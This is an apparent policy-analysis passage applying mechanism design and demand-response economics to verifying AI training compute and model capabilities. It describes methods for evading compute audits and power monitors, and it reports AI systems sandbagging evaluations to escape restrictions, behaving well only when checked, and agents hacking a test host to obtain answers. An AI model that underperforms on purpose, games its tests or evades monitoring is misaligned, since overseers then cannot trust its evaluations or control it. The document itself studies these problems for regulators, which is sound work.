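where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For each token, a parameter takes about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training code works out how to adjust the model. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

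Developers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They should document their assumptions. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A margin of 30% is reasonable for an estimate made before training ends, but it matters near a threshold. If a run used 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer reported 7.7 × 10²⁴, the true figure would still be within 30% of the report. The words "best judgement" presumably rule out doing this on purpose, but an auditor would have trouble proving intent.

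### Compute accounting

An auditor can check more than the arithmetic of a single report. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, in which a data-centre operator shows that its chips were too busy with permitted work to have carried out a forbidden training run. The operator doesn't have to explain every chip-hour, as long as the unexplained hours are too few for such a run.

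The developer first declares its chips. Inspectors count them, check their identifiers and install cameras so that nobody can add or remove chips unnoticed.

The developer also keeps a registry of what the chips do. For a training run, the registry includes the data, the settings, the random seeds and regularly saved copies of the model, so that someone else can repeat the run.

The auditor then re-runs a few short segments of training. For each one, it trains from one saved copy and checks that the result approximately matches the next. This takes far less compute than the original run, but it requires a data centre that both sides trust, because the registry contains some of the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fabricate results it never computed, so the auditor needs further tests to detect this.

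The balance comes last. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer is barred from training any undeclared model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and that it has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The auditor believes that nobody can train at more than 50% utilisation, so one chip-hour yields at most 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

| Item, over 100 days | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
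| Capacity of the 10,000 chips | 24.0 |
| Declared training run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10.0 |
| Answering customers' requests | 8.0 |
| Switched off for repairs | 1.5 |
| Unexplained | 4.5 |

The unexplained hours could have produced at most 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too little for the forbidden run. But if the auditor can confirm only 6 million of the 8 million hours reported as spent on customers, the unexplained hours rise to 6.5 million, or up to 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is enough for the run. The developer would then have failed to rule out the forbidden run, though this wouldn't prove that it cheated.

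A balance that passes for one period can also fail when two periods are combined. The developer could save a half-trained model and continue training it in the next 100 days, when another 4.5 million hours might go unexplained. The unexplained hours from both periods would be enough for 1.62 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the auditor has to carry them forward from one period to the next.

### When the chips do more work than the run required

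Training produces intermediate results that the chips use again later. To save memory, developers often discard some of them and recompute them when needed. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The declaration can be honest, because the European Commission lists this kind of recomputation among the operations that developers need not count.

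The auditor, though, still has 5 × 10²⁴ operations unaccounted for. A developer that falsely claimed to have done this much recomputation in each of two such runs would have 10²⁵ operations to use on a hidden model.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to close the gap. The auditor could estimate how many operations the hardware performed and cap how far that number may exceed the declared one. The strictest cap would forbid recomputation, which would substantially reduce efficiency. Alternatively, the auditor could count chip-hours and credit each declared run with only the hours an efficient developer would have needed. The balance above uses this second method, so a run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP accounts for exactly 10 million chip-hours.

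This second method brings back the baseline problem. Nobody observes how many hours a run should have taken, and the developer gains by overstating that number. If the auditor accepted a claim that the developer's code reaches only 30% utilisation, the declared run would account for 16.7 million hours instead of 10 million. The extra 6.7 million hours would be enough to hide the forbidden run, which needs 5.6 million.

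Assuming 50% efficiency for every developer prevents this but is hard on honest ones. A developer that actually achieved 40% spent 12.5 million hours on the run and can't explain 2.5 million of them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor could help developers reach the assumed efficiency, possibly with compensation.

They also describe how a developer can hide work when an auditor has to infer it from physical measurements. Suppose the readings show that one server did either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and that another did either 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer can claim 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second when they really did 200 of B and 200 of A respectively, hiding 200 units in total. The remedy is to accept only combinations of claims that use the hardware as efficiently as possible, so that the developer gains nothing by choosing the smaller figures.

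### Paying a developer to defer compute

A regulator might be able to copy the self-reported baseline directly from demand response. A developer would declare how much compute it plans to use next month, and the regulator would sometimes pay it to postpone part of that use, perhaps to gain time to evaluate a worrying model. No published work seems to propose this, so the analysis below is an inference and uses invented numbers.

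Suppose the developer plans to use 10 million chip-hours, and the regulator pays it $3 for each declared hour it doesn't use. If the regulator calls on it, the developer will cut back to 6 million hours. It then earns $12 million if it declared its plans honestly, but $18 million for the same cut if it declared 12 million hours. So the developer, like the electricity customer, wants to overstate its plans.

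If the regulator doesn't call, the developer has to use the extra 2 million hours or pay a penalty for missing its figure. The cost of using them depends on whether it rents or owns its chips. A developer that rents chips at $2 an hour loses $4 million. One that owns chips that would otherwise stand idle can run pointless calculations on them and pay only for electricity, which comes to $200,000 at 10 cents an hour.

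With a 20% chance of a call, the lie brings in $1.2 million on average. It costs the renter $3.2 million and the owner $160,000, so only the renter is honest. By the limit derived for households, the regulator could call on the renter up to 40% of the time but on the owner only about 3%. At that lower rate, it would need 31 developers in the scheme to have one available on average. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts only a handful of companies at the frontier.

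Even 10 cents may be too high, because an AI developer can nearly always find a useful experiment to run in the extra hours. The regulator could offer a reward other than money, such as a faster review of the next model, but the developer would have the same incentive to exaggerate.

Compute thresholds give developers a reason to understate their plans, so a developer near one might hesitate to inflate them. But the two incentives would cancel out only by chance, because neither the reward nor the threshold depends on how much that developer stands to gain from the other.

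Electricity is scarce at particular hours, so moving consumption from the afternoon to the night solves the grid's problem. But a training run that finishes a month late produces the same model, so the delay would be worth paying for only if the regulator or someone else made good use of the month.

### Measuring instruments in 2025 and 2026

The closest equivalent to a meter would be reports from the chips themselves, each signed with a cryptographic signature that nobody else could forge. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. These second processors could combine their records into a statement that a model used less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the actual figure.

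This was still a proposal in April 2025, and Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break a similar technology, a highly certified Intel security module, in 2020. If existing chips prove too insecure, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Checks that use network equipment avoid the need to trust the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the auditor record a time and a digital fingerprint for all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared workloads match that traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder measure: dividing the chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The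 chips could still answer text requests but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought this could be done within a year using existing technology. It might also interfere with permitted work on images or video.

Power sensors have advanced the most in the past year. But a developer might be able to disguise training as inference, the everyday work of answering requests. Scher and Thiergart thought making training 20% slower might be enough. On a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $11 million at the prices and speeds used above, the disguise would add $2.2 million. That is one answer to the earlier question of what it costs to make a large run look small, and it is far too little to deter a developer with $50 million to gain.

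Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether disguised training can be detected from the current a chip draws. He clamped a sensor to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained a statistical model only on the declared work, which was inference and idling, and the model flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

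Earlier classifiers, which learned from examples of training, had done worse against disguises that weren't in those examples. Kimpson cites one whose detection rate fell to 43%. His own test was limited to a single chip and a small model, and no operator adjusted the disguise to beat the detector.

The method also depends on a recording that contains only the declared work, but the operator controls the chip while the auditor records it. The alarm threshold is the level that 5% of the recorded windows exceed, so it rises to the level of training once training makes up 5% of the recording. Kimpson found that adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to 340 windows of declared work cut detection to zero in a test where training ran alongside inference. The monitor raised no alarm on declared work, so the auditor would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

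This is baseline inflation again, with training instead of the bakery's empty ovens. An inspector could read the code during the recording, but Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors may struggle to be sure it is the code actually running.

Measuring a whole building's power draw would require fewer sensors but reveal less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular pulse that training steps leave in a facility's power draw, about once a second in its illustrations. Filtering out a narrow band of frequencies around that pulse removes it and leaves the rest of the power draw unchanged. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

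Auditors could immediately use methods that rely on paperwork and people. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits in which cloud companies calculate each customer's compute from allocation logs and billing records, using the same four quantities as the Commission's hardware formula. Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspectors could start counting chips within a year.

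Whistleblowing needs no new technology either, and an anonymous tip exposed Ketchup Caddy. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might know that a report was false. They recommend regular private meetings between employees and auditors, so that nobody stands out by attending, and perhaps financial rewards. A developer could still limit knowledge of a false report to a few loyal people, and that gets easier as AI takes over more of the work.

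### What the accounts leave out

A balance covers only the chips that the auditor knows about. A dishonest developer would leave real chips out of its report, whereas Ketchup Caddy sold reductions that didn't exist, and no test at a declared site can reveal the omitted chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory, where few companies are involved, instead of searching for secret data centres. Satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI. Chips already sold are harder to track, because someone has to find out where they are now.

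A developer could hide a training run by splitting it across sites and using the unexplained hours at each. Two data centres that each pass the audit with 4.5 million unexplained hours have 9 million between them, enough for 1.62 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training across distant sites is becoming more practical, and Scher and Thiergart think that even clusters of a few thousand chips may need monitoring. The auditor would have to add up the unexplained hours at every site a developer uses. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that, when the chips are rented, this requires competing cloud companies to share information about their customers.

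A developer can also stay below a threshold without lying. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples, but not the compute used to generate publicly accessible data. It also excludes the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a new one. A developer could therefore spend 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a parent and another 9 × 10²⁴ on a model that learns from it. Neither model would cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, although training the two took 1.8 × 10²⁵. Because both reports would be true, better auditing can't fix this, but changing the counting rules could. The Commission has said that its list of exclusions may change.

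Training compute is also becoming a less reliable measure of capability. A FLOP yields more capability as algorithms improve, whereas a kilowatt-hour saved helps the grid equally whichever appliance the customer switched off. Scher and Thiergart expect much of the danger to come eventually from further training or heavier use of existing models, neither of which requires a large new run. In the balance above, the unexplained hours allowed 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, too little for a forbidden model that needed 10²⁵. If better algorithms reduced the compute needed by 30%, the same hours would be enough, and the developer would still pass the audit.

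## Capabilities can be hidden but not faked

As training compute becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do, regulators will have to rely more on tests of the model itself. A developer can deliberately make a strong model fail a test, but it can't make a weak model pass a sound one. The falsification cost is therefore close to zero for understating capability and prohibitive for overstating it.

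The economist Roger Myerson gave the example that a good pianist can play badly on purpose, but a bad pianist can't play well. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, show how this limits who a prize can be reserved for. Suppose strong candidates always pass a test if they try and weak ones always fail. The examiner can reserve a prize for strong candidates by giving it to those who pass, but can't reserve one for weak candidates, because strong candidates would fail deliberately to get it. Lighter duties for less capable AI models create the same problem, because a developer could qualify for them by making a capable model fail its tests.

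The result holds only if the examiner cannot tell a deliberate failure from a real one. If candidates could only take the test properly or visibly refuse it, the examiner could reserve the prize for weak candidates. Experiments on detecting sandbagging are in effect attempts to help auditors distinguish deliberate failures from real ones.

Exaggeration is easier to prevent than concealment, even with an imperfect test. Suppose a weak model has a 10% chance of passing a hard test. If its developer claims the model is strong, passing would bring in $70 million in extra sales and failing would cost $10 million in penalties. The false claim would earn $7 million on average but cost $9 million, so the developer won't make it. This penalty doesn't deter concealment, because a developer hiding a model's strength never claims that the model is strong.

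The test has to be secure, though, because a weak model that has the answers can pass it. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to get the answers to their own test.

### When the revelation principle survives

The proof of the revelation principle in the first section assumed that a participant could send any report. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, asked what happens when the available reports depend on the participant's true type. Write M(θ) for the set of types that type θ can claim to be, including itself. The principle holds if

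θ′ ∈ M(θ) and θ″ ∈ M(θ′) together imply θ″ ∈ M(θ).

Green and Laffont's nested range condition requires that if A can pose as B, and B can pose as C, then A can pose as C. The condition is necessary and sufficient, according to *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020).

Deliberate failure meets the condition. A model that can score 80 can pose as one that can score only 60, which can pose as one that can score only 40, and the first model can also pose as the third by scoring 40.

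Small exaggerations don't meet it. Suppose models deserve scores of 50, 55 or 60, and a developer can add up to five points by training its model on similar questions. Training can then raise a 50 to 55 or a 55 to 60, but not a 50 to 60. A regulator that wants to certify only models that deserve at least 55 can set the pass mark at 60. Developers of the 55s will inflate their scores and pass, and the 50s will fail. No rule based on honest scores has the same result, because if a score of 55 were enough to pass, developers of the 50s would inflate their scores to 55.

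These scores are invented, but they have much the same structure as Green and Laffont's own counterexample, which Strausz (2017) explains in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*. He also repairs the principle by separating what participants say from what they must prove. The regulator could ask developers what score their model deserves and require those that answer "55" to produce a 60. A developer with a 55 can then tell the truth and still get its certificate. If the regulator has a punishment that every type of developer dislikes, such as a large fine, it can achieve the same outcomes without specifying the proof in this way.

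*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best rules without the principle is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every large case. This is true even if there are only two possible decisions and every participant has the same preferences.

### Who can pose as whom

Bergemann and colleagues apply this theory to an AI system whose designer doesn't know its capabilities or preferences. The system's type includes the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs and the information it will receive. They write *t* ⊵ *t*′ if type *t* can pass every test that type *t*′ can. In their main example of such an order, *t* can take every action that *t*′ can and receives information at least as precise.

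A type can claim to be any type below it in this order. The order satisfies the nested range condition, so Bergemann and colleagues can prove a revised revelation principle: a designer loses nothing by considering only direct mechanisms in which the system reports honestly and then does as the mechanism recommends. The incentive-compatibility condition now has to hold only for lies that the system can tell:

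U(*t*, *t*) ≥ U(*t*′, *t*) for every *t*′ with *t* ⊵ *t*′,

where U(*t*′, *t*) is the most that a system of type *t* can get after claiming to be *t*′. A mechanism must also never recommend an action that the reported type couldn't take.

The words "the most" matter because the system acts after it reports. It could claim that it can't write software exploits, get access to a company's code because of that claim, and then write exploits. A mechanism therefore has to deter combinations of lying and disobeying, even if neither would benefit the system on its own. Similarly, an electricity customer can overstate its baseline and then cut its use by less than it appears to.

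### The sandbagging example

Bergemann and colleagues use a simple model to study systems that underperform on tests. The right action is a number *s*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The AI system sees *s* but the designer doesn't. The designer prefers *s*, and the system prefers *s* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and its preferred action. A system of capability *c* can't take an action above *c*.

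The designer can't pay the system, but it can forbid actions above a cap *a*, which might represent a spending limit or restricted access to tools. The system then takes the action

min{*s* + *b*, *c*, *a*}.

If the designer knew *b* and *c*, it would set the cap at min{*c*, 1 − *b*}. A cap *a* binds only when *s* is above *a* − *b*. The best single action for those cases is the average of *s* across them, (1 + *a* − *b*)/2, which equals the cap when *a* = 1 − *b*. A more biased system should therefore have a tighter cap.

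Suppose there are two possible systems. The weaker has capability 0.7 and bias 0.1, so its ideal cap is 0.7. The stronger has capability 1 and bias 0.4, so its ideal cap is 0.6. If the designer announces these caps, the stronger system can underperform on the test, pass as the weaker one and get a cap of 0.7. It prefers the higher cap because it favors higher actions than the designer does.

Caps can therefore depend on honest reports only if a higher certified capability never brings a tighter cap. The designer's expected loss, for any cap between *b* and *c*, is

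*a* × *b*² + (1 − *a*)³/3 − 2*b*³/3.

| Cap | Loss from the weaker system | Loss from the stronger system | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal cap for each | 0.0153 | 0.0747 | 0.0450 |
| 0.7 for both | 0.0153 | 0.0783 | 0.0468 |
| 0.6 for both | 0.0267 | 0.0747 | 0.0507 |
| No cap | 0.0153 | 0.1173 | 0.0663 |

If the two systems are equally likely, the designer does best by capping both at 0.7. The result is only slightly worse than with full knowledge, and much better than with no cap. If nine systems in ten are the stronger kind, the best common cap falls to about 0.62, and the weaker system loses permissions it would have used well.

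Bergemann and colleagues prove the general version. If bias rises with capability, the designer gains nothing by testing systems and setting separate caps instead of one common cap. If bias falls with capability, the designer does as well as if it knew everything. Suppose the stronger system had a bias of 0.1 and the weaker one 0.4. Their ideal caps would be 0.9 and 0.6, so the stronger system would benefit from showing its strength. The weaker one would benefit from the looser cap but couldn't pass the test for it.

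If moderately capable systems are the most biased, the best policy sets the same cap for a range of them and a looser cap for systems that demonstrate capability above that range.

The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which Bergemann and colleagues quote, already resemble these caps because they tie deployment to evaluated capability. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets stricter requirements for models with greater potential for catastrophic risk. If the strongest models are also the most biased, a strategic system would score low to avoid the stricter treatment of high scorers. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. They add that a system may not need to understand its situation to behave this way. If developers retrain or remove models whose misconduct they detect,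 the models that remain may be those that misbehave only when nobody is checking.

The example makes strong assumptions. The designer knows exactly how bias varies with capability, the system knows its own type, and they interact only once. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) proves a similar revelation principle for interactions that unfold over time. That result doesn't remove the ratchet effect, because a regulator can still replace the rules after seeing an honest report.

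### From an AI system to its developer

No published work seems to apply these results to a developer facing a regulator, so this application is an inference. The developer takes the place of the AI system, and conditions on release take the place of caps. The developer's bias is how much more freely it would release a model than the regulator would like.

This bias probably rises with capability. A stronger model earns its developer more money when released widely, and it can do more harm to people who aren't its customers. If so, a regulator that can only set the conditions of release gains nothing by asking developers how capable their models are. But if the developers of the strongest models also had by far the best safeguards, the regulator could safely give them more freedom, and they would want to prove how strong their models were.

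In general, a regulator must not leave a developer worse off for proving that it has more capabilities. The same rule appears in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023), where an agent can hide projects from a decision-maker but can't invent them. The agent is willing to reveal every project if and only if revealing more never lowers its payoff.

Regulators can still put stricter duties on stronger models, as long as the developer gets something in return or can't avoid the duties by reporting weaker capabilities. California and New York largely take the second approach, but under the American voluntary framework a developer can still avoid stricter duties with a low score.

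In the general version of their model, Bergemann and colleagues let the designer attach rewards to reports and actions. Rewards can fail to make reports honest only if some types form a circle in which each can pose as the next. Systems that can pose only as weaker ones never form such a circle, so a designer with unlimited rewards can always make it worthwhile for a strong system to report its strength truthfully. A reward for an AI system may be just a number in its training, which the designer can increase at no cost, but a developer would want money.

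### Three ways to close a $30 million gap

Suppose reporting a strong model as "high" is worth $70 million to its developer, after accounting for duties and delays, and reporting it as "low" is worth $100 million. Only one of ten developers has a strong model. The other nine can't pass the test for "high", and a "low" report is worth $100 million to each of them too. Without some remedy, all ten report "low".

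The regulator could pay $30 million for a "high" report. In demand response, this kind of payment would attract false claims, because anyone can burn extra power to support a high baseline. Here, only a developer with the strong model can collect it. The public would be paying a company for building something dangerous, but the payment wouldn't add to the company's present reasons for building it, because the company would end up with the same $100 million by concealing the model. The company gains only in comparison with a regulator that can see capabilities directly, which would leave it with $70 million. The payment could also take a form other than cash, such as a faster review, which might be worth as much.

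The payment is harder to set if the regulator doesn't know the size of the gap. If the gap could be as much as $30 million, the regulator has to offer $30 million to be sure of honest reports, just as the electricity aggregator had to offer every household $1.15. A developer that would have been honest for $10 million then receives $20 million more than it needed.

Alternatively, the regulator could make a "low" report less attractive by attaching duties that cost $30 million. That would remove the reason to lie, but nine honest developers would pay $270 million in total so that the regulator could learn of one strong model. Adding the duties makes more sense if they are useful in themselves, or if strong models are common.

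A fee wastes less than a duty, because the regulator can pass the money on. It could charge $3 million for each "low" report and pay $27 million for the "high" one. Every developer would then end up with $97 million, and the nine fees would exactly cover the payment. The budget would balance only if the regulator guessed the number of strong models correctly. If there were two strong models, the regulator would collect $24 million and owe $54 million.

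The remaining option is to penalise concealment. The expected penalty has to be at least $30 million, so if the regulator catches one concealed model in ten, the fine has to be at least $300 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small even if the state caught every case. The EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, which could be enough if the chance of detection were about 5%.

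| Remedy | Strong model, "high" report | Strong model, "low" report | Weak model, "low" report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Pay $30 million for "high" | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Add $30 million of duties to "low" | $70 million | $70 million | $70 million |
| Charge $3 million for "low", pay $27 million for "high" | $97 million | $97 million | $97 million |
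| Expected penalty of $30 million for concealment | $70 million | $70 million | $100 million |

Each remedy only brings the developer of the strong model to the point of indifference, so a regulator would want to go slightly further.

The penalty is the most attractive option in principle because it costs the public little, leaves honest developers of weak models alone, and keeps the cost of the duties on the company whose model made them necessary. But to impose it, the regulator has to show that a developer hid a capability. A failed test doesn't show that, so the regulator would need other evidence, such as internal documents or information from employees or perhaps rival firms. The payment for "high" needs only a passed test, which is much easier to verify. A regulator with weak powers of investigation may therefore have to rely on payments, even if they are unpopular, or tie the duties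 to something other than reported capability.

### When silence is bad news

Could a regulator avoid all this by assuming the worst of any developer that doesn't report? Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that sellers with good products will voluntarily reveal their quality, because buyers will be suspicious of those who don't.

Suppose five developers score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a test of how well their safeguards resist attack. Each can prove its score or stay silent, and customers prefer higher scores. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average, 60. The developers with 80 and 100 do better by publishing. The other three then average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. The remaining two average 30, so the developer with 40 publishes. Customers now know that the silent developer scored 20. Economists call this process unravelling.

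Voluntary disclosure works because the developers that want to stand out can prove they are different. With dangerous capabilities, the developers that want to stand out are those with weak models, but only those with strong models can prove what their models can do. Suppose a regulator knows only that five developers' models have an average score of 60 for hacking ability, and a high score brings restrictions. The developer whose model scores 20 would like to prove that it is weak, but the other four can make their models score 20 as well. If the regulator treats silence as a score of 100, all five will submit a score of 20, and the regulator will still know only the average.

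Unravelling could return if a developer could show that its model was weak with evidence that the developer of a strong model couldn't produce. A verified record of training compute might be such evidence. If the auditor knew about all of a developer's chips, the developer could open its records to prove that it had trained its model with 10²⁴ FLOP and not 10²⁶. A regulator could then reasonably treat a refusal to open them as a sign of a large training run. This is an inference from the disclosure argument, and it would gradually weaken as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a strong model.

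Even where the argument applies, people don't follow it as closely as the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which senders could disclose private information to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. A regulator of frontier AI gets little feedback of this kind, because it sees only a few major models a year and may never learn what a developer left out.

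Reports that cover several subjects may make this worse. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose information about more than one attribute. They expected receivers to become more suspicious about the attributes they left out, particularly if they disclosed only one, but receivers didn't. A detailed account of a model's biological risks could similarly distract readers from the lack of results on hacking.

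People are also less suspicious when suspicion would lead to an unpleasant conclusion. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet had participants read messages about either a neutral subject or something that affected their self-image. Compared with those reading neutral messages, participants were less sceptical when the sceptical reading threatened their self-image, but no more sceptical when it flattered them. An official who had publicly vouched for a company might similarly be less sceptical of its claims, although the experiment didn't test officials.

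Public information can reduce disclosure too. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, study cases where receivers also see a noisy public signal of what the sender knows. If the signal is favourable, receivers think better of a silent sender, so the sender has less reason to disclose. In their laboratory experiment, senders disclosed less as the signal became more favourable. Receivers can end up knowing less than they would without the signal. The loss is greatest when the signal is moderately accurate, because it then changes what receivers believe but is too noisy to replace the missing disclosure. A developer's good reputation for safety might similarly leave readers of its reports less informed.

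A VoxEU column on this research advises policymakers to help customers "understand the sound of silence". A regulator could do that by listing the capabilities every report must cover and requiring developers to write "not tested" where they have no result. This would reveal that a developer had skipped the hacking test, but not that it had run the test and deliberately made its model fail.

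## Menus, licences and auctions that reveal information through choice

A regulator can also learn about developers from what they choose, without asking them for a report. Electricity suppliers learn about their customers this way when they sell cheaper power to those who agree to lose it first in a shortage. Customers who accept show that an outage would do them little harm. Such schemes are called indirect mechanisms, and three recent proposals apply them to AI.

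### Bidding in rounds

An auction with a moving price is one kind of indirect mechanism. In the earlier example, a grid operator needed cuts from two of three customers: a cold store, a laundry and a foundry, with costs of $50, $80 and $120. The operator could announce a payment of $200 and lower it until only two customers were still willing. The foundry would drop out at $120, and the operator would pay the other two $120 each.

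The VCG mechanism led to the same payments, but it required everyone to report their costs. Here the operator learns only that a cut costs the two winners less than $120. This gives them some protection from the ratchet effect, because the operator can't use their exact costs to set tougher terms next year.

Abedrabboh and Al-Fagih add that consumers find it hard to express their preferences in a single bid, especially a day ahead, so bidding in rounds suits them better. But they also find that many published schemes take a long time to reach a result. In the example, the price falls to $120 in eight steps of $10, but it would take 800 steps if each were 10 cents. Some schemes also require each participant to solve several optimisation problems at every step.

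Privacy is incomplete too, because a customer's changing bids can reveal roughly how much it values power. And experienced customers may bid falsely in the early rounds. Suppose the operator instead raised the price from zero until two customers accepted. The laundry should accept at $80, but if it suspected that the foundry needed much more, it could hold out until the price was almost $120. Abedrabboh and Al-Fagih note that the designers of several schemes didn't investigate whether false early bids would be profitable.

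### A menu with two options

A menu avoids the rounds, because each customer chooses once from a list of contracts. The economists Hung-po Chao and Robert Wilson developed the theory of priority service, in which the contracts differ in how reliably they provide power.

Suppose a summer has 100 hot hours, and power runs short in ten of them. A swimming pool and a bottling plant can each use 100 kilowatt-hours in every hot hour. A kilowatt-hour is worth 30 cents to the pool and $1.30 to the plant. The supplier offers a firm contract for $2,000 and an interruptible one for $1,200, under which it cuts the customer off in the ten short hours. The table shows the value each customer has left after paying for each contract.

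| Customer | Firm contract | Interruptible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming pool | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Bottling plant | $11,000 | $10,500 |

The pool chooses the interruptible contract and the plant chooses the firm one. The interruptions cost the pool $300 and the plant $1,300, so any discount between those figures separates them. With a discount of $200 both would choose the firm contract, and with $1,500 both would choose the interruptible one. In general, a customer accepts interruptions if

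*v* < *D*/*K*,

where *v* is what a kilowatt-hour is worth to it, *D* is the discount and *K* is the number of kilowatt-hours it would lose. Here the cutoff is 80 cents. The supplier doesn't learn whether the pool's figure is 30 cents or 60, but it knows whom to cut off first.

*Resource Adequacy with Renewables and Storage* (2026) explains that Chao and Wilson's condition for such a menu is that reliability must not fall as the customer's valuation rises. Otherwise a customer with a high valuation would gain by imitating one with a low valuation. This is similar to the rule that a developer must not lose by proving that its model is more capable.

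Under the menu, the plant has a reason to be honest even without an audit or penalty. If it pretends that outages don't matter to it, it loses $1,300 worth of power to save $800. The supplier also doesn't need to estimate a baseline, because it sells a fixed amount of power and can see whether it has switched a customer off.

A choice can go out of date, though. *Resource Adequacy with Renewables and Storage* points out that a household values the grid less when its battery is full than late in a long spell without wind or sun. One remedy is to offer a new menu each time a customer needs power. In *Control of Charging of Electric Vehicles through Menu-Based Pricing* (2016), a charging station offers each arriving driver prices that depend on how much energy the driver wants and how soon. If each price equals the extra cost of serving that driver, the driver's best choice is also best for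 everyone together. If the station adds a profit margin, some drivers leave even though charging their cars would have been worth more than it cost.

### Buying the baseline

A utility can also make a customer buy its baseline in advance and sell back what it doesn't use. Suppose power costs 50 cents per kilowatt-hour on one day in four and 10 cents on the others. The utility sells it in advance at the average price of 20 cents, so the bakery from the first section buys 100 kilowatt-hours for $20. On an expensive day it uses 70 and sells back 30 for $15, the same amount it earned when the programme knew its true baseline.

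If the bakery claims a baseline of 130, it has to buy another 30 kilowatt-hours for $6. It can sell them back for $15 on an expensive day but only $3 on a cheap one, so on average it gets back the $6 it paid and gains nothing. Claiming the false baseline is then an ordinary bet on the price of power. The bakery could still profit if it knew a heatwave was coming and the utility hadn't allowed for that in its price.

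A regulator could adapt this for developers that want to understate their training compute, though this is an inference. For example, it could require developers to buy compute allowances in advance, at $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP with no refunds, and to pay $5 million per 10²⁴ FLOP for anything beyond their allowance. A developer that plans to use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but buys an allowance of only 10²⁵ saves $10 million now and pays $50 million later. A developer that is unsure of its plans would buy enough to have an 80% chance of staying within its allowance. The scheme works only if an auditor can measure the compute used, including any at undeclared sites.

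### Data centres that must pay for the power they request

Utilities have recently started to ask companies that build data centres for this kind of commitment. A company planning one data centre can request power from several utilities and build wherever it gets the best terms. If requests cost little, a utility can't tell how much of the demand in its queue is real.

Tomich (2026), in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, reports that by the summer of 2025 AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, had requests from 50 customers for 30 gigawatts, about three times New York City's peak demand. The utility had stopped connecting new data centres in 2023 because it couldn't keep up. In July 2025 the state's utility regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered it to introduce a separate tariff for new data centres that need more than 25 megawatts.

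Under the tariff, a data centre pays for up to 85% of its contracted capacity, even if it uses less. The law firm Vorys puts the previous maximum at 65%. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks* adds that contracts last 12 years, including up to four years in which the minimum charges rise. Leaving early costs three years of payments. Customers that don't meet strict credit standards must put up collateral worth half their minimum charges.

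The minimum charge still leaves some room to exaggerate. At 85%, a customer that expects to use 85 megawatts can contract for 100 without the minimum raising its bill. At the old 65%, one that expected to use only 65 could do the same.

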